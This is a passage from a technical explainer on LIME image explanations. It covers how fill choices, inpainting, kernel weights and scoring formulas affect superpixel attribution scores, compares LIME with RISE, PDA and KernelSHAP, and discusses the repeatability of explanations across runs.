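A fill that clearly differs from the region avoids the mean-fill problem but makes the test image less like the intact photographs that classifiers learn from. Their outputs for images full of flat patches can be erratic. In an example from Agarwal and Nguyen, a network's output for a freight car was 0.832. It fell to 0.391 when a grey square covered part of the car, and to 0.003 when grey superpixels covered the background and left the car visible. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that the background matters far more than the car.

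Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this distortion missingness bias. They measured it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks of similar size. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and so needs a value at every position. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each square into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the square's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so the researchers could hide a square by dropping its token. For ResNet-50, they painted the square black.

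With half the squares black, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes that had nothing to do with the photographs, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. With only a quarter of the image black, its new predictions were already largely unrelated to the original ones. Its predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues used a saliency map, which rates pixels by how sensitive the output is to them, to remove the least important squares first. ViT-S usually kept its original prediction or switched to a related class.

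Agarwal and Nguyen found the same pattern in LIME's own test images. They ran LIME with grey fill on 200 photographs, using 500 masks for each. The classifier gave about 20.5% of the resulting 100,000 images one of three labels: jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom with grey-brown fronds). If the labels had been spread evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, those three would have made up 0.3%.

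Jain and colleagues then tested how the bias affects LIME's explanations. They used eight fill colours, setting red, green and blue each to its lowest or highest value, and compared the top-ranked squares for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, explanations of the same answer made with different colours agreed barely more than random ones. The comparison didn't apply to ViT-S, because dropping tokens involves no fill colour.

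They also hid the top-ranked squares to see how soon the network's prediction changed. With ResNet-50, LIME's ranking did no better than a random one. Black squares anywhere were enough to disrupt the network's predictions, so this test could neither confirm nor disprove the ranking. With ViT-S, hiding squares in the order given by the network's own LIME explanation changed the prediction sooner than following explanations made for other networks or random ones.

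Most of these experiments used squares, but the bias also affected SLIC superpixels. When Jain and colleagues blacked out 50 superpixels in images that had more than 130, ResNet-50 made the same kind of errors. The average colour of the data set and random colours were about as bad as black. Blur was less harmful. So were very large squares, which suggests that dividing an image into fewer, larger regions reduces the problem. They did not test LIME's default, which fills each region with its own mean colour. This leaves a test image much closer to a photograph, so their results count mainly against fixed colours.

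### Classifiers that tolerate missing regions

One can also change the classifier instead of looking for a better fill. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the squares blacked out at random. Its predictions became much more stable, and LIME's ranking did better than a random one. But the explanation then describes the retrained network, which may rely on different evidence than the network people use.

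Dropping tokens doesn't change the network, but it works only for transformers and requires access to their internals, so LIME is no longer model-agnostic. Because superpixels don't line up with the square patches that tokens represent, Jain and colleagues dropped every token that touched a hidden superpixel, which removes somewhat more of the image than the mask specifies. When a transformer received black squares instead, it was less steady than with dropped tokens but still much steadier than ResNet-50.

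However, fills can still distort a transformer's predictions. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, trained a vision transformer to find tumours in brain scans. When they blacked out parts of a scan away from the tumour, the prediction could switch from "tumour" to "healthy" although the tumour was still visible. An explanation based on such predictions could attribute the diagnosis to healthy tissue.

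Their remedy, MCal, corrects the classifier's outputs without changing the classifier itself. If v is the list of raw class outputs for a masked image, MCal replaces it with Wv + b, where W is a table of numbers and b is a list of constants. Sridhar and colleagues choose W and b so that the corrected outputs for masked images match, as closely as possible, the class that the network gave the unmasked image. This means fitting six numbers for two classes but about a million for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and fitting so many can go wrong when examples are scarce. The researchers recommend separate corrections depending on how much of the image is hidden, because the bias grows as more of it is hidden.

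After this correction, LIME's top-ranked regions on the brain scans were better at preserving the classifier's original answer when shown alone. Across the medical data sets, MCal often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did, with far less computation. However, the correction is designed to restore the original class even when the mask covers the tumour itself, so it may also weaken some of the real effects that an explanation needs to find.

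*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) describes a procedure that uses an attribution method to choose image regions, replaces them, and adds the altered images to the training set. It replaces the regions with a mix of blur, mean colour and a version that keeps only coarse detail, on the grounds that any one of them alone removes too much or too little. It avoids black patches, noise and foreign backgrounds because they can distort the meaning of the picture.

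### Outlines that survive the mask

A superpixel's border tends to follow the edge of an object. If the mask hides only a bird, it leaves a grey patch in the shape of a bird, which the classifier can still use as evidence of the bird.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that a mask alone can often reveal an image's class. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and eight attribution methods that rate single pixels. For each photograph they made a black-and-white mask marking the highest-rated pixels, then trained a network to predict the class from the masks alone. With the best method's masks it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs and 10% for guessing.

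They describe the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the class C, the mask M and the filled image x′,

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is all the information the filled image contains about the class. The first term on the right, the quantity of interest, is the information the visible pixels add once the mask is known. The second is the information in the mask alone, and the third is what the mask would still add once the filled image is known. With a flat fill, anyone can read the mask directly off the image, so the third term is zero and doesn't offset the second. Rong and colleagues trained a small network to spot filled pixels, and it made almost no mistakes.

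These figures don't carry over directly to LIME. The masks in the experiment marked the pixels that mattered most for each photograph, so the choice of pixels already depended on the class. LIME chooses superpixels by coin toss, so only the superpixel borders in its masks carry information about the class, and Rong and colleagues did not test those. They also trained a network specifically on masks, whereas an ordinary classifier may be little affected by the outline of a grey patch. Leakage through the outline could explain why Inception-v3 still recognised 13.3% of the grey birds, but so could the surroundings. A plain grid avoids this kind of leak because its squares have the same outlines in every image.

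Another remedy is to fill the hidden pixels with colours that blend into their surroundings. Rong and colleagues set each hidden pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, and added a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also hidden, the program solves the equations for all of them together. Across a large superpixel, the colour would change smoothly from one border to the other, without a sharp edge. Softening the edges of the mask has a similar purpose.

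To test the new fill, they ranked the eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The two rankings were unrelated with a fixed colour (rank correlation −0.01), but the correlation rose to 0.61 with the blended fill. The results probably still depend partly on the shape of the masks. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that smoothing the attribution maps, which changes only that shape, shifted the results in most comparisons with this fill.

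### Generated fills and LIME-G

Agarwal and Nguyen proposed filling hidden superpixels with plausible new content. This could in principle solve all three problems, because the fill differs from the original region, the test image looks like a photograph, and no patch shows the region's outline. Their version of LIME, LIME-G, fills the hidden regions using an inpainter, a neural network trained to complete pictures with missing parts. The inpainter takes the image and the mask as input. Everything else in LIME stays the same.

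The comparison of LIME-G with grey-fill LIME used 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from Places365, a collection of scenes, with 50 superpixels and 1,000 masks per image. Localisation error is the share of images in which a box drawn around the high-scoring area overlaps too little with a box that people drew around the object. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the classifier's output as the program removes pixels, starting with the highest-scoring ones.

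| Lower is better | LIME, grey fill | LIME-G |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation error, ImageNet | 28.05% | 26.55% |
| Deletion, ImageNet | 0.1355 | 0.1171 |
| Deletion, Places365 | 0.1919 | 0.1582 |

The gain in localisation is small, and an explanation can locate the object without identifying what the classifier used. The deletion results are clearer, although that test replaces pixels with a fixed value and so also has a missingness problem. The two versions were about equal on a third measure, which crops the image to the high-scoring area and classifies the crop.

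LIME-G's scores were also more repeatable on average. Agarwal and Nguyen ran both versions five times per image, with a fresh set of 500 masks each time, and LIME-G's five maps resembled one another more than LIME's did. For one photograph of a white dog, the classifier's output was near zero for almost every grey-filled image, whichever regions the mask hid, so LIME was fitting little more than noise. The output for the generated images usually stayed high and fell when the dog's eye disappeared. The images on which LIME was more repeatable than LIME-G mostly showed birds and medium-sized objects.

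The main objection to inpainting is that it may restore the evidence it was supposed to remove. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept a bird and used an inpainter to replace the background, it painted feathers and beaks into the scenery. LIME's masks are prone to the same problem because they usually leave part of the object visible, and the inpainter can extend it. A region can then score near zero, even if the classifier relies on it, because the inpainter can reconstruct its contents from the rest of the picture.

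Lindl and colleagues found that an inpainter can rebuild a hidden object from a few pixels the mask leaves uncovered. They replaced LIME-G's inpainter with a newer one, LaMa, and gave it a photograph in which a superpixel covered three rose hips but missed a thin rim around them. LaMa used the rim to rebuild the rose hips, and the classifier's output stayed high. When the mask extended 8 pixels beyond the superpixel's border, LaMa painted background instead and the output dropped sharply. Their method, LILI, therefore combines LaMa with expanded masks.

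The expansion also hides part of the neighbouring superpixels in each test, which makes the scores less precise about location. Expanding a square superpixel 32 pixels wide by 8 pixels on each side makes it 48 pixels wide, with 2.25 times the area. In a grid of such squares with half of them hidden, this expansion would leave about 27% of the image visible instead of 50%, and the inpainter would have to fill in nearly three-quarters of the image.

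A more realistic image is not necessarily a better test. Lindl and colleagues compared 50,000 masked images with 10,000 real photographs using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two sets of images differ in the features an Inception network extracts. The distance was 6.7 for LaMa, 30.5 for mean fill and 56.5 for the inpainter in LIME-G. By this measure, LIME-G's images were less realistic than flat patches of mean colour, so realism may not explain its advantage over grey fill. An inpainter that restored every hidden object perfectly would have a distance close to zero, so a low distance can't show that the evidence has gone.

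Newer generators have similar difficulties. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text descriptions, to replace an object with the classifier's second choice. It hides at most 50% of the image, because beyond that the model often just adds another object. By contrast, about half of LIME's masks hide more than half the regions. Generated fills make more sense when the user knows what should appear instead. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) cites medical studies that replaced lesions with realistic healthy tissue, which gives the comparison a clear meaning.

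Generating the fills also takes time. For 1,000 masks, LIME-G's inpainter takes more than three minutes on a graphics processor, at about 0.2 seconds per image, and about 25 minutes on an ordinary processor. Lindl and colleagues chose LaMa partly for its speed, although slower models produce more convincing pictures.

Inpainters differ in what they tend to paint, so a score may partly reflect the choice of inpainter. One way to check is to repeat the test with a different one. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) did this in a study of which objects matter most when people and AI models describe a scene. After removing objects with one generator, the study rebuilt all 1,306 altered scenes with another of a different design, and the main difference between people and models remained.

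## Turning the classifier's answers into region scores

Once the classifier has processed all the test images, LIME has a mask and an output for each one. With 60 regions and 1,000 test images, the masks form 1,000 rows of 60 ones and zeros, each paired with one output. The surrogate model summarizes this data as one score per region and a constant.

### The weighted regression

For a mask z, the surrogate predicts the output

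g(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + β_d z_d

Here d is the number of regions and β_j is the score of region j. The intercept β₀ is the predicted output for an image with every region hidden. Scores are in the same units as the classifier's output, so a score of 0.6 means showing the region raises the predicted probability by 0.6.

LIME chooses the intercept and scores that make this total as small as possible:

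Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − g(zᵢ))² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

The first part adds up the squared errors over all test images, with a larger weight πᵢ for images closer to the original. The classifier's output for image i is yᵢ. The second part penalises large scores, which makes the fit a ridge regression and keeps it stable when there are few masks. LIME's default penalty, λ = 1, shrinks the scores by a little under 1% with 1,000 masks and 60 regions. Because this effect is small, Garreau and Mardaoui leave the penalty out of their analysis.

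In the original paper, Ribeiro and colleagues instead select K regions with Lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then fit the selected regions by least squares without a penalty. For the dog with the guitar, they used K = 10. Every unselected region therefore gets a score of zero, even if its effect is only slightly smaller than that of the tenth region. Ridge regression gives every region a score, so one can choose which regions to show when displaying the explanation.

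### An example with three regions

Suppose an image of a dog has three regions (head, body and background), and the classifier's output for "dog" is

f = 0.05 + 0.5 × head + 0.2 × body + 0.2 × head × body

where each name stands for one if the region is visible and zero if it is hidden. The last term adds 0.2 only when the head and body are both visible. The background has no effect. There are eight possible masks, and if they all have equal weight and there is no penalty, the best surrogate is 0 + 0.6 × head + 0.3 × body + 0 × background. Each row below covers two masks, one with the background and one without.

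| Head | Body | Classifier's output | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| hidden | hidden | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| shown | hidden | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| hidden | shown | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| shown | shown | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The head's score is the average output with the head visible minus the average with it hidden, or 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60. The body's score, calculated the same way, is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30.

The usual measure of local fidelity is R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the surrogate reproduces. The four outputs have a variance of 0.115 around their mean of 0.45. The surrogate is off by 0.05 on each one, so its mean squared error is 0.0025. R² is therefore 1 − 0.0025/0.115, or about 0.98.

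Although the fit is nearly perfect, the scores differ from the effects of hiding one region in the original image. Hiding the head lowers the output by 0.7, from 0.95 to 0.25, and hiding the body lowers it by 0.4. These falls are larger than the scores because hiding either part of the original image removes the 0.2 that the classifier adds when both parts are visible. The scores also average over images in which the other part is already hidden, so there is no 0.2 to lose.

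LIME's documentation encourages users to read a score as the effect of removing a word or region. A blog post in the code repository uses the example of a text classifier that gives "atheism" a probability of 0.57. The words "Host" and "NNTP" have weights of 0.14 and 0.12, and the post states that removing both brings the probability close to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. This subtraction works when the words or regions contribute independently. In the dog example, it predicts 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35 for the image without the head, but the classifier's actual output is 0.25.

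### The cosine kernel

The function that sets the weights is called the kernel. LIME's code measures the distance between a mask and the list of all ones, which represents the original image. It uses the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. For lists of ones and zeros this simplifies to

D = 1 − √(share of regions shown)

and the weight is

π = exp(−D² / (2 × 0.25²))

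The value 0.25 is the kernel width. A larger width makes the weights more equal.

| Regions hidden | Distance D | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 0.02 |

The weights fall with distance from the original image, but LIME rarely draws masks close to it. With 60 regions, about three-quarters of the masks hide between 26 and 34 of them, and their weights run from 0.61 down to 0.39. Only about one mask in 15,000 hides 15 regions or fewer. The weighting therefore lowers the average number of hidden regions only from 30 to about 29. Under the default settings, LIME's "local" scores describe how the classifier responds to images with about half their regions hidden.

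The weights matter more when there are few regions. With LIME's default weights on the eight masks of the dog example, the head scores 0.65 and the body 0.35, roughly halfway between the equal-weight scores and the effects of hiding one region. If the background were divided into 58 pieces, making 60 regions in total, the scores would return to about 0.60 and 0.30.

### A different kernel in the papers

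Several papers describe a kernel that behaves very differently. Ribeiro and colleagues define the weight as exp(−D²/σ²), where σ is the width, and suggest the ordinary straight-line (L2) distance for images. SLDS LMU's *LIME and Neighborhood* repeats that recommendation. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, apply the straight-line distance to the masks. The square of that distance is simply the number of hidden regions, s, so the weight becomes

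π = exp(−s/σ²)

With σ = 0.25, the weight is exp(−16s), so hiding a single region cuts it to about one ten-millionth. In an example with 20 regions, Tan and colleagues calculate a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰ for a mask that hides half of them. The cosine kernel gives the same mask a weight of 0.50.

Tan and colleagues conclude from these tiny weights that the ridge penalty dominates the fit and pulls the scores towards zero. That follows from their formula, but a width of 0.25 makes little sense for that distance. They show that weighting the masks can be replaced by drawing them with a different probability of showing each region, 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)). At σ = 0.25, a given region would be hidden about once in nine million draws, so virtually every test image would be the original. Garreau and Mardaoui give the cosine distance and a width of 0.25 as LIME's defaults, and VisuaLIME's documentation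 gives the same width for the original software. Under those settings, LIME's explanations can still vary from run to run, but not because the weights vanish.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe a different way of drawing masks. They first pick how many regions to draw, with each number equally likely, and then draw that many at random. With 60 regions, about a quarter of the masks would hide 15 or fewer, so the sample would include many images close to the original, whereas the coin tosses in the software produce almost none. A version of LIME implemented from the paper alone will therefore be more local than the package.

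Defaults vary between packages. Xplique uses the straight-line distance with a width of 45, and according to its documentation, all the weights will be close to zero if the width doesn't suit the size of the input. In DIANNA's *Source code for lime_image*, a wrapper around LIME, the default width is 25. With the cosine kernel, the smallest possible weight would then be 0.9992, so all masks would count almost equally. A report of LIME scores should state both the kernel and the width, because the effect of the width depends on the distance used.

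### What the scores approach with many masks

With more and more masks, the scores settle at fixed values. Garreau and Mardaoui call these values the limit explanation and derived a formula for them that holds for any classifier with bounded output, which includes every classifier that returns probabilities. Without the ridge penalty, the score of region j approaches

β_j = (1/c) × (σ₁ E[πf] + σ₂ E[πz_j f] + σ₃ Σ_{k≠j} E[πz_k f])

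Here E is the average over all masks, f is the classifier's output for the masked image, and π is the mask's weight. The constants c, σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ depend only on the number of regions and the kernel width. σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ are unrelated to the width σ in Tan and colleagues' kernel. All four constants are calculated from three averages: α₀ = E[π], α₁ = E[πz₁] and α₂ = E[πz₁z₂].

- c = (d − 1)α₀α₂ − dα₁² + α₀α₁
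- σ₁ = −α₁
- σ₂ = ((d − 2)α₀α₂ − (d − 1)α₁² + α₀α₁)/(α₁ − α₂)
- σ₃ = (α₁² − α₀α₂)/(α₁ − α₂)

The formula becomes much simpler when the kernel is very wide. All the weights are then 1, so α₀ = 1, α₁ = 1/2 and α₂ = 1/4. Substituting these values gives c = 1/4, σ₁ = −1/2, σ₂ = 1 and σ₃ = 0. Since each region is visible in half the masks, E[z_j f] is half the average output with region j visible, and the score is

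β_j = 2(E[f | z_j = 1] − E[f])

The term E[f | z_j = 1] is the average output over the masks that show region j. For the dog's head, the formula gives 2 × (0.75 − 0.45) = 0.6, as before. It also equals the average output with the region visible minus the average with it hidden.

The limit explanation is linear in the classifier, so if a classifier's output is the sum of several functions, each region's score is the sum of its scores for those functions. In the dog example, the constant 0.05 contributes nothing, 0.5 × head gives the head 0.5, and 0.2 × body gives the body 0.2. With equal weights, the joint term 0.2 × head × body gives each of them another 0.1. If a system averages the outputs of five networks, its explanation is the average of the five networks' explanations, provided that all use the same regions and fill. The rule doesn't carry over from a network's raw class outputs to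 its probabilities, because converting one to the other is not linear. LIME can therefore rank regions differently depending on which it receives.

### The linear classifier

For a linear classifier with coefficients λ_u, showing region j instead of its fill changes the output by exactly the amount in the earlier formula, β_j = Σ λ_u (ξ_u − ξ̄_u), whichever other regions are visible. The classifier is therefore a weighted sum of the mask entries, and the regression recovers that sum, apart from the small effect of the penalty. The kernel makes no difference because the surrogate fits every mask exactly. Hiding one region at a time would give the same scores.

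Garreau and Mardaoui checked the formula on a handwritten digit, using a made-up linear classifier whose coefficients grew towards the lower right corner. They ran LIME five times with black fill, and the scores matched the formula. One superpixel in that corner had large coefficients but scored zero because all its pixels were already black. A region's score therefore depends on both how sensitive the classifier is to the region and what the region contains.

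### Adding up gradients over superpixels

Neural networks are not linear, but one can approximate them with a linear function and apply the same formula. The gradient gives the rate at which the output changes when one pixel's value changes slightly. The gradient at the original image alone poorly predicts the effect of removing a patch, because the output can rise and fall between the original and the filled image, and the gradient can be close to zero when the prediction is very confident.

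Garreau and Mardaoui therefore averaged the gradient over a series of blends between the original image ξ and the fully filled image ξ̄:

g_u = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_u ((1 − α)ξ + αξ̄) dα

Here α runs from 0, the original, to 1, the filled image. Putting g_u in place of λ_u in the linear formula gives an approximate score for each region:

β_j ≈ Σ (ξ_u − ξ̄_u) g_u

Each term of the sum is one pixel's integrated gradient, which is itself used as an attribution score. If the classifier is smooth enough, LIME's score for each superpixel should therefore resemble the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients.

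To test this, they compared the five highest-scoring superpixels from each method on 1,000 small CIFAR-10 photographs and 1,000 larger ones from an ImageNet competition. The Jaccard index is the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists that share none. Two random lists of five from 60 superpixels would give about 0.05.

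| Network | Layers | Photographs | Jaccard index, top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 1 | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 |
| VGG-like network | 4 | CIFAR-10 | 0.81 |
| VGG-like network | 8 | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 |
| VGG-like network | 12 | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | 88 | ImageNet competition | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | 121 | ImageNet competition | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | 159 | ImageNet competition | 0.35 |

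An index of 0.35 means the lists typically share two or three of their five superpixels. This is far more than chance would produce, but too little to treat one method as a substitute for the other. The index falls as depth increases among the CIFAR-10 networks, which all received the same photographs. It is lower still for the ImageNet networks, but this drop is harder to interpret because the images changed too. Sampling error in LIME's scores probably also lowers the overlap. Even where the lists agreed, the scores were quite different.

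Integrated gradients need only 20 gradient calculations in this comparison, against LIME's 1,000 queries, but they require access to the network's internals. They also fail for classifiers whose output changes in steps, such as a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A random forest's output stays constant until a pixel value crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and every approximate score is zero. LIME can still explain such a classifier because it makes large changes to the image.

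### Other ways to score the regions

Regression is only one way to turn masks and outputs into scores. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) separate the scoring formula from the other steps of several explanation methods so they can apply different formulas to the same test images.

The simplest method, used in prediction difference analysis (PDA), hides one region at a time and records how far the output falls. It needs only one query per region, plus one for the original image, and all its test images are close to the original. But it misses evidence that appears twice. If a classifier recognises a dog whenever at least one eye is visible, hiding either eye has no effect, and both score zero. Pihlgren and Främling extended PDA to masks that hide several regions. A region's score is then the output for the original image minus the average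 output over the masks that hide that region.

RISE scores a region by the average output over all test images that show it. It fits no surrogate, so it doesn't require the regions' effects to be additive. However, a region with no effect scores the average output over all masks, not zero, so only scores above or below that average show an effect. In the dog example, the average is 0.45. RISE gives the head 0.75, the body 0.60 and the background, which has no effect, 0.45.

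KernelSHAP approximates Shapley values. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that region is revealed, over all the orders in which the regions could be revealed one by one. In the dog example, the head adds 0.5 if it is revealed before the body and 0.7 if it is revealed after, so its Shapley value is 0.6. The body's is 0.3. The Shapley values add up to the difference between the output for the original image and the output with everything hidden, here 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

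KernelSHAP finds these values with a regression like LIME's, but without the ridge penalty and with different weights. A mask that shows k of d regions has the weight

π = (d − 1) / (C(d, k) × k × (d − k))

where C(d, k) is the number of masks that show exactly k regions. The formula divides by zero for the original image and for the fully hidden one, which amounts to an infinite weight, so the surrogate has to match both exactly. With 60 regions, all the masks that hide exactly one region have together about 15 times the weight of all those that hide 30. Nearly all the masks in LIME's sample hide roughly half the regions.

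The four methods agree more often than one would expect from their formulas. If every possible mask is included with equal weight, a region's RISE score is the average output over all masks plus half its LIME score. Its PDA score is the original image's output minus that average, plus half its LIME score. LIME, RISE and PDA therefore rank the regions identically. LIME with equal weights also gives exactly the Shapley values when no more than two regions interact at a time, as with the dog's head and body. The methods give different results when evidence is redundant or needs many regions at once.

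| Scoring method | Dog example: head, body, background | Two regions, either one is enough | Three regions, all needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding one region at a time | 0.7, 0.4, 0 | 0 each | 1 each |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.6, 0.3, 0 | 0.5 each | 0.25 each |
| RISE | 0.75, 0.60, 0.45 | 1 each | 0.25 each |
| Shapley value | 0.6, 0.3, 0 | 0.5 each | 0.33 each |

The last two columns are for classifiers that output 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant fourth region would score 0 with every method except RISE, which would give it 0.75 in the "either one" case and 0.125 in the "all needed" case.

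Garreau and Mardaoui found that when a classifier needs p regions at once, LIME with a wide kernel gives each region a score of about 1/2^(p−1). The Shapley value for each region is 1/p. With five regions, the LIME score is about 0.06 and the Shapley value is 0.20. LIME's scores are low because random masks seldom show all five regions together. They are also low when superpixel boundaries split a single piece of evidence into several regions, for the same reason.

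Pihlgren and Främling compared the formulas on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using either 49 grid squares or about 49 SLIC superpixels. They hid pixels in order of score, once starting from the lowest and once from the highest, and averaged the network's output over each run. The results below are the lowest-first average minus the highest-first average, in percentage points. The difference is large if the output stays high when low-scoring pixels are hidden but falls sharply when high-scoring ones are. Their version of LIME weights all masks equally.

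| Masks | PDA | LIME | KernelSHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One region hidden at a time | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| One region shown at a time | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| 50 random masks | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| 400 random masks | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| 4,000 or 8,000 random masks | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| 400 masks, fewest hidden or shown first | 9.0 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 15.0 |

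With enough random masks, the choice of formula hardly matters, and how the masks are drawn matters far more. The formula does matter in the row with 50 random masks. The regression has 50 unknowns (49 region weights and an intercept), so 50 masks leave no extra data to average out the noise, whereas RISE and PDA still average about 25 outputs per region.

The last row resembles KernelSHAP's usual sampling, which starts with masks that hide or show very few regions. Even KernelSHAP did better with random masks, which surprised Pihlgren and Främling. Their KernelSHAP figures are weaker evidence than the others because their formula multiplies the outputs and mask entries, but not the intercept, by the weight, which departs from the usual weighted regression. The test fills hidden pixels with a flat colour and rates explanations by how well they predict the effect, so it can't show which scores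 would be most useful to a person looking at the image.

### Displaying the scores

Users rarely see the region scores themselves. According to Garreau and Mardaoui, the usual display highlights the superpixels with the highest positive scores, most often the top five. Ribeiro and colleagues also showed only positive regions, because these suggest why the network might predict a class.

A top-five display is easy to read, but it doesn't show how large the scores are. Suppose the top six regions in one image score 0.50, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02. The display highlights five patches, although only the first matters much. If the top six in another image all score between 0.10 and 0.11, the display still highlights five, although the sixth is about as important as the fifth and another set of random masks could easily swap them. It also highlights five patches when every score is close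 to zero, as long as five are positive.

The function in frankkramer-lab's *lime pro* discards the region scores and returns only a map of the selected positive regions. The same toolkit has a separate function for negative regions, which frankkramer-lab calls a "Lime Con Map".

A negative score means that the output for the class tends to rise when the program hides the region. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the dog's face might have a strongly negative score for "cat" because it makes the classifier favour "dog". If the explanation shows only positive regions, the dog's face looks the same as an irrelevant piece of wall. Negative regions matter most when the classifier is wrong or undecided, because they may show what kept it from choosing the correct class.

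Other displays keep more information. According to the source code for *plot image*, LIME for R can colour regions that contradict a class and let users set a minimum absolute score instead of a fixed number of regions. The picture is left empty when no region reaches that minimum. VisuaLIME's introductory example colours positive regions green and negative ones red, and limits the share of the image that the coloured regions cover. This helps when superpixels differ greatly in size, because five small ones can cover less of the picture than one large one.

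Pihlgren and Främling turned region scores into a smooth heat map by adapting a technique from RISE that hides regions with soft edges. Each pixel receives an average of the nearby regions' scores, weighted by how strongly each region's mask covers it. A pixel covered equally by two regions with scores of 0.6 and 0.3 gets 0.45. With SLIC superpixels and LIME, this raised the result in their hiding test from 17.4 to 18.2. The map still comes from about 49 region scores, so its fine detail reflects the shape of the masks rather than separate measurements.

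None of these displays shows how well the surrogate fits. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that LIME can estimate the fit from its test images and present it to the user, and the Python package does calculate R². Tan and colleagues show an image for which LIME's R² is close to zero, which means the scores account for almost none of the variation in the classifier's output.

LIME calculates R² on the same masks it used to fit the surrogate, so R² can overstate how well the surrogate matches the classifier. With 60 regions and 1,000 masks, outputs unrelated to the regions would still produce an R² of about 0.06. With 61 masks, the surrogate could match nearly any outputs, and R² would be close to 1. A fairer check is to run the classifier on new masks and compare its outputs with the surrogate's predictions.

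## How many samples make the scores repeatable

LIME draws its masks at random, so two runs with the same image and settings give different scores. In *SLICE*, Bora, Terhörst and colleagues (2024) ran LIME repeatedly on a photograph that the Inception v3 network labels "Egyptian cat". Some superpixels that counted as evidence for the cat in one run counted as evidence against it in another. Drawing more masks makes the scores vary less between runs, but it doesn't remove differences caused by the segmentation or the fill.

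### Masks, segmentation and fill

An experimenter can isolate the effect of the masks by keeping the segmentation and fill fixed and changing only the masks' seed, the number that starts the random generator. Quickshift, LIME's default segmentation, also uses random numbers, so Tan and colleagues gave it the same seed in every run to keep each image's superpixels the same.

Segmentation settings can greatly change an explanation. Rashid and colleagues divided a photograph of a hyena into 50, 100, 150 and 200 superpixels and averaged the scores over ten runs of 1,000 masks each. With 50 superpixels, a few regions stood out. With more superpixels, the scores shrank and became more alike. Slight noise in an image can also move superpixel borders, because a pixel about equally far from two SLIC centres may switch from one to the other. Scores from different segmentations refer to different regions,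 so one has to give each pixel its region's score and compare the segmentations pixel by pixel.

Tan and colleagues also compared six fills: black, white, red, blue, yellow and each region's mean colour. Even with more than 2,000 masks, explanations with different fills agreed on the top region less than 70% of the time on average. Some of that disagreement probably comes from the masks, because explanations from their version of LIME also varied a lot when the fill stayed the same.

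### Measuring agreement between runs

Rank correlation compares how two runs order all the regions. Spearman's version is 1 if the orders are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With several runs, one can average it over all pairs of runs, as *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) does.

The Jaccard index compares only the top regions. Two lists of 20 regions with an index of 0.4 share about 11. If the image has 60 regions, two random lists would share about seven, for an index of 0.2.

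These measures can give very different results. Suppose that 5 of 60 regions affect the prediction and take the top five ranks in the same order every time, while the other 55 have no effect and are ranked at random. The Jaccard index for the top five is 1, but the average rank correlation is only about 0.23.

The standard deviation of a region's score across runs measures how much the score changes, in the units of the classifier's output. Bora and colleagues also measure how often a score changes sign, using the entropy −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the probability that the score is positive. The entropy is 0 if the sign never changes and 1 if both signs are equally likely. A region with no effect will have a positive score about half the time, however many masks LIME draws, so its entropy stays high. *OptiLIME* (2020) uses two indices, one for whether repeated runs select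 the same features and one for whether a feature's coefficients agree across runs.

### The standard error of a score

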